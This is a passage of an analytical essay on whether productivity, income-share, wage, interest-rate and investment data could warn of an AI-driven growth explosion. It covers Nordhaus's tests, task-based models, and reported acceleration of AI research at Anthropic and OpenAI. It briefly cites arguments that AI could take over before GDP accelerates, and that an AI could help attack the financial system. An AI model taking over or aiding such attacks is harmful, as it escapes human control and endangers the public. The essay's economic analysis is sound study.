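Later official figures are lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. The bureau's September release put labour productivity growth in non-farm business at 2.1% for 2025, and the November revision raised this to 2.3%. Hours worked grew by 0.4%, so output would have had to grow by about 3.1% for his estimate to be right, but it grew by 2.7%.

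Even 2.7% productivity growth in 2025 would have been a slowdown, since the same revision puts growth in 2024 at 3.2%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1%. In its July grades, Brynjolfsson's own lab found no break in labour productivity growth.

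Even if the pickup is real, AI may not have caused it. Carollo and colleagues judge that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that AI has so far had little effect on aggregate productivity. The timing counts against Brynjolfsson's reading, but it does not rule out that AI contributed to the latest figures.

Brynjolfsson also offers an explanation, the productivity J-curve, for why gains from a new technology show up late. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and collect data before the technology pays off. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work as input but do not count most of the results as output.

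Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI and then overstate it afterward. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and sales drop to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has also produced valuable new procedures. The following year all 100 return to ordinary work and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, more than twice the true gain of 10%.

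The error in economy-wide growth depends on how fast this hidden investment is growing relative to measured output. If it rises from 1% to 2% of measured output within a year, the statistics understate that year's growth by about one percentage point. If it then stays at 2%, they no longer understate growth. Hidden investment could mask a rise in productivity growth for some years, but to mask continuing acceleration it would have to take an ever larger share of the economy's resources. The data-centre boom does not add to this hidden investment through buildings and chips, because the national accounts already count them as investment.

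The J-curve predicts weak productivity figures early on, so the neutral grades for productivity are less reassuring than they look. It also makes Brynjolfsson's claim hard to test. Slow growth can mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth can mean that the returns have arrived, so productivity figures cannot confirm the theory without a separate measure of the hidden investment. Carollo and colleagues find little effect so far, but they think it likely that AI will eventually have large and persistent effects on productivity.

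## When the tests could miss an approaching singularity

Nordhaus expected the change to come slowly enough for people to notice it and prepare. He projected that the capital share would reach 80% only around 2100, which would leave plenty of time. But a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of his paper argued that the explosion begins only once machines cross some threshold of self-improvement, and that before then the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

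### If the trend breaks

The 72-year wait calculated from the share-ratio formula assumes that computers improve by 10% a year and that the elasticity of substitution stays at 1.25, but either could change. The table varies one or both and keeps the growth of capital per worker at 2.5% a year.

| Case | Years for capital's share to rise from 40% to 80% | Rise in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers improve 10% a year, elasticity 1.25 | 72 | 0.6 points |
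| Computers improve 50% a year, elasticity 1.25 | 17 | 2.5 points |
| Computers improve 10% a year, elasticity 2 | 29 | 1.5 points |
| Computers improve 50% a year, elasticity 2 | 7 | 6 points |

Nordhaus can fairly reply that he meant the tests to be repeated. If the capital share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year and began to rise by 2.5 points a year, the change would stand out within a few years. One year of data would not be enough, since labour's share fell by 1.9 points in the year to mid-2026, probably because profit margins widened.

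The tests can detect a break without giving warning of it. If capital's share is 40% and effective capital suddenly starts growing by 52.5% a year, output growth jumps to 21%. The economy passes Nordhaus's threshold in the first year, while capital's share is still far below 80%.

Repeating the tests gives much more warning if the break comes early, while the fast-improving capital is still a small part of the economy, than if it comes late. If information capital earns only 5% of income, the same jump in its rate of improvement, from 10% to 50% a year, adds 2 percentage points to output growth, which statisticians would probably detect within a few years. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth would pass 20% about 23 years after the break, or somewhat sooner if the capital stock also grew faster.

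Participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared Nordhaus's work with a model by David Roodman, who fitted a curve with random shocks to the long-run growth of world output. Roodman's approach makes another acceleration look much more likely than Nordhaus's does. One commenter thought Nordhaus's method no more trustworthy than Roodman's, because Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly recent data and made stronger assumptions about technology. But the commenter also expected periods of stagnation to persist, and so would have added at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's forecast. Based only on such economic arguments, the commenter would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, without ruling it out.

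### If automation leaves the capital share unchanged

Rerunning the tests helps only if the approach to a singularity shows in the data, and in some models it hardly does. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe production as a large set of tasks. Capital performs a fraction b of them and labour performs the rest. The tasks complement each other, so a great deal of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set out the production function for the simplest version of this model. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and every unit of capital or labour equally productive, it becomes:

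1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

The ratio of the two income shares follows from it:

capital's share / labour's share = (b/(1 − b))² ÷ (K/L)

Automation raises capital's share by raising b, but capital accumulation lowers the share by raising K/L, because capital becomes abundant while the tasks that need people stay scarce. If the two effects offset each other, the share stays constant, as in the first three rows below. In the last two rows, automation continues but the capital stock stops growing.

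| Tasks done by capital | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 80% | 32 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 33% |
| 95% | 722 | 267 | 178 | 33% |
| 98% | 722 | 578 | 134 | 77% |
| 100% | 722 | 723 | 1 | 99.9% |

Between the first row and the third, output per worker rises a hundredfold but the capital share stays at one third, so an economist applying Nordhaus's share test would see no sign of an approaching singularity. Once capital can do every task, output is proportional to effective capital, as in Nordhaus's limiting case, and growth explodes if machines keep improving. His elasticity test would also mislead, because the elasticity between tasks is below one throughout.

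The example depends on a convenient choice of numbers. If capital per worker had stayed at 2 while b rose from 50% to 80%, the capital share would have risen from 33% to 89%. Keeping the share at one third until full automation would take infinite capital, so with any finite stock the share must rise as the last few tasks are automated. That rise would be a warning, but it may come late, and how much time it gives depends on how quickly those last tasks are automated.

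Other models suggest that the problem extends beyond one contrived example. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation, the capital share stays near 36% while growth accelerates. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study an economy in which production generates data, data makes machines better at more tasks, and those machines produce more data. Growth becomes explosive once they let capital accumulate. They contrast this with Nordhaus's 2021 result because, in their model, labour and capital need not be easy substitutes overall at any date.

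Wages are also an unreliable guide. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that with fixed amounts of capital and labour, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them by making labour less scarce. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work. The table shows the same pattern, with the wage falling from 178 to 1. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, whether that takes 20 years or five. In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, wages rise rapidly all the way to the singularity. If wages instead follow Korinek and Suh's pattern, his 2015 wage test could turn positive, then negative again just as full automation approached.

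### Whether hard tasks slow the explosion too

The features that hide an explosion in the task model may also delay it. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that machines cannot yet do well "weak links", because output depends on the worst-performing task in the chain. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a fraction s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ between tasks, output is multiplied by:

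(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so if σ is 0.5, perfect automation of software raises GDP by about 2%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the part they assign to cognitive work, raises GDP by just 18%.

They also simulate the future with two speeds of automation. If automation continues at the pace seen across US private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even in the fast case, growth stays well above normal but below 20% for a decade or more, which is a serious point in Nordhaus's favour.

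Jones and Tonetti run the slow case with three assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, never do 3% of them, or approach full automation without reaching it. The first assumption leads to explosive growth and the second to stagnation. Yet growth is indistinguishable across all three for the next 75 years, so no test based on growth rates could tell them apart during that time.

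The dates also depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines had performed in each industry over the past century, a step they call "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation cuts the minimum advantage they infer for machines in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their results for future growth are also preliminary. In a critical blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth in 2040 from their fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, believing automation will come sooner.

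*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to these weak links. For the tests, the speed of automation matters as much as the elasticity. If hard tasks take decades to automate, growth will rise gradually and give warning, but the same model implies very little warning if AI masters them in quick succession.

### If AI speeds up AI research first

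AI companies could also change a great deal before the national economy does. A company that makes up 0.1% of GDP can double its output in a year and add only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. If it produces a much better AI researcher, the consequences may be far out of proportion to its size.

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is an overrated guide to when powerful AI will arrive and how suddenly. He thought AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all. He also advised caution in using Roodman's model, whose median projection has world output becoming infinite in 2047, to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Nordhaus's use of US data partly addresses this objection, since growth should speed up in a few advanced countries before it does worldwide. Kokotajlo accepted that point in a forum reply, but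 thought most of his arguments also applied to the leading country.

There is now some evidence of fast change inside AI companies. METR, an outside evaluator, had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. US productivity growth stayed ordinary over roughly the same period.

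Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time jump a year later. One doubling at each company would be much less alarming than a process that keeps compounding.

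OpenAI's data raise a similar question. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis with Tom Cunningham for METR, covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

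That break is striking, but AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its executives described the March 2026 model as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog of ordinary human work could produce the same break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

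Loss also leaves out a large part of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve in reply, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though its models improved greatly. A test based on loss alone would have missed that progress, and a test based on GDP might similarly miss the next stage.

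### Whether weaker AI would move the economy first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the main reason to expect GDP growth to rise early enough to give warning. Before anyone builds an AI capable of an explosion, companies will have built slightly weaker ones that are already valuable enough to transform the economy. He expects world output to complete a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold. On this view, the world would pass through a Nordhaus singularity before the most extreme phase, and Nordhaus's tests would have several years of unusual growth to detect.

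The argument depends on firms having time to put the weaker systems to use. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats the gap between hugely useful but sub-human AI and human-level AI as the central uncertainty. If that gap lasts ten years, firms can reorganise around each generation of models, and productivity should rise well before human-level AI arrives. With a gap of only two years, the investment lags described by Brynjolfsson's J-curve could easily hide most of the effect on productivity. Regulation might hide more of it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments keep capable AI out of industries such as housing and medicine, so that very strong systems exist without making everybody rich.

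The figures so far fit Kokotajlo's ordering somewhat better than Christiano's, since research at one leading company has probably sped up a good deal while national productivity has not. They don't refute Christiano, who can reply that today's systems are still some distance from the kind that would cause an explosion.

Much depends on whether research has weak links of its own. Suppose human work accounts for half the cost of AI research and computing for the other half. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, even infinitely productive researchers would raise research output by only 35%, so a doubling would require more computing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from METR's findings that a doubling driven by more research labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow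 progress later. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the acceleration, AI labour did not produce the doubling, and Davidson's inference fails.

Weak links may also affect AI's dangers differently from its benefits. Jones observes that damage to one link can break a chain, so an AI that excels only at software might help someone attack the financial system long before it could raise growth much. The capital share will not provide warning of that kind of harm.

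### Interest rates and investment

Productivity and income shares describe what has already happened. Financial markets and company budgets reflect what people expect, so they might react sooner.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and even less if they expect AI to kill them, so lenders demand a higher return. In the standard formula without uncertainty, the real rate is a measure of impatience plus the ratio of expected consumption growth to the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which describes how willing people are to shift spending between years. If that elasticity is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% raises the rate by five percentage points.

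Nordhaus's 2015 text has interest rates falling to zero as the singularity approaches, but his own model implies that they rise. Near the singularity, each unit of capital yields more output every year, so the return on capital rises as fast as computers improve. Since the model has one product that people can either consume or invest, a rising return on capital means a rising real interest rate. Anyone who relied on the 2015 text would therefore treat falling rates, rather than rising ones, as a sign that the singularity is near.

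Uncertainty makes interest rates a much weaker signal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an economy with rare jumps in the productivity of the AI sector. Long-run growth in the model averages about 7% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point. Safe bonds are worth most to people if no boom arrives, and because people cannot rule that out, they still pay a high price for them. The Stanford tracker's "mild" grade for the ten-year real rate is therefore hard to interpret, since a half-point rise could reflect expectations of very fast growth or government borrowing.

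The investment data are clearer. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they forecast a total of about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 total equals 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, though some of the five companies' spending is abroad.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the productivity gain that would justify these budgets. In their model, a firm's best capital stock rises in proportion to its productivity, so the spending projected through 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which raises the top of the range to 58 points. Spread over four years, that is about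 12% a year on top of normal growth. Even in this outcome, part of a scenario they call "singularity", annual growth would probably average less than Nordhaus's 20%.

The method assumes that the companies are right, or at least not systematically too optimistic. Telecommunications firms also invested because they expected huge demand, and many went bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter also treat dollar spending as real investment, which overstates the build-up when chip prices surge, as they have in 2026. Still, the investment data moved in 2024, well before any clear change in productivity. Rising budgets give some indication of how soon the companies expect returns, but not of whether people will have time to adapt to the economy that produces them.
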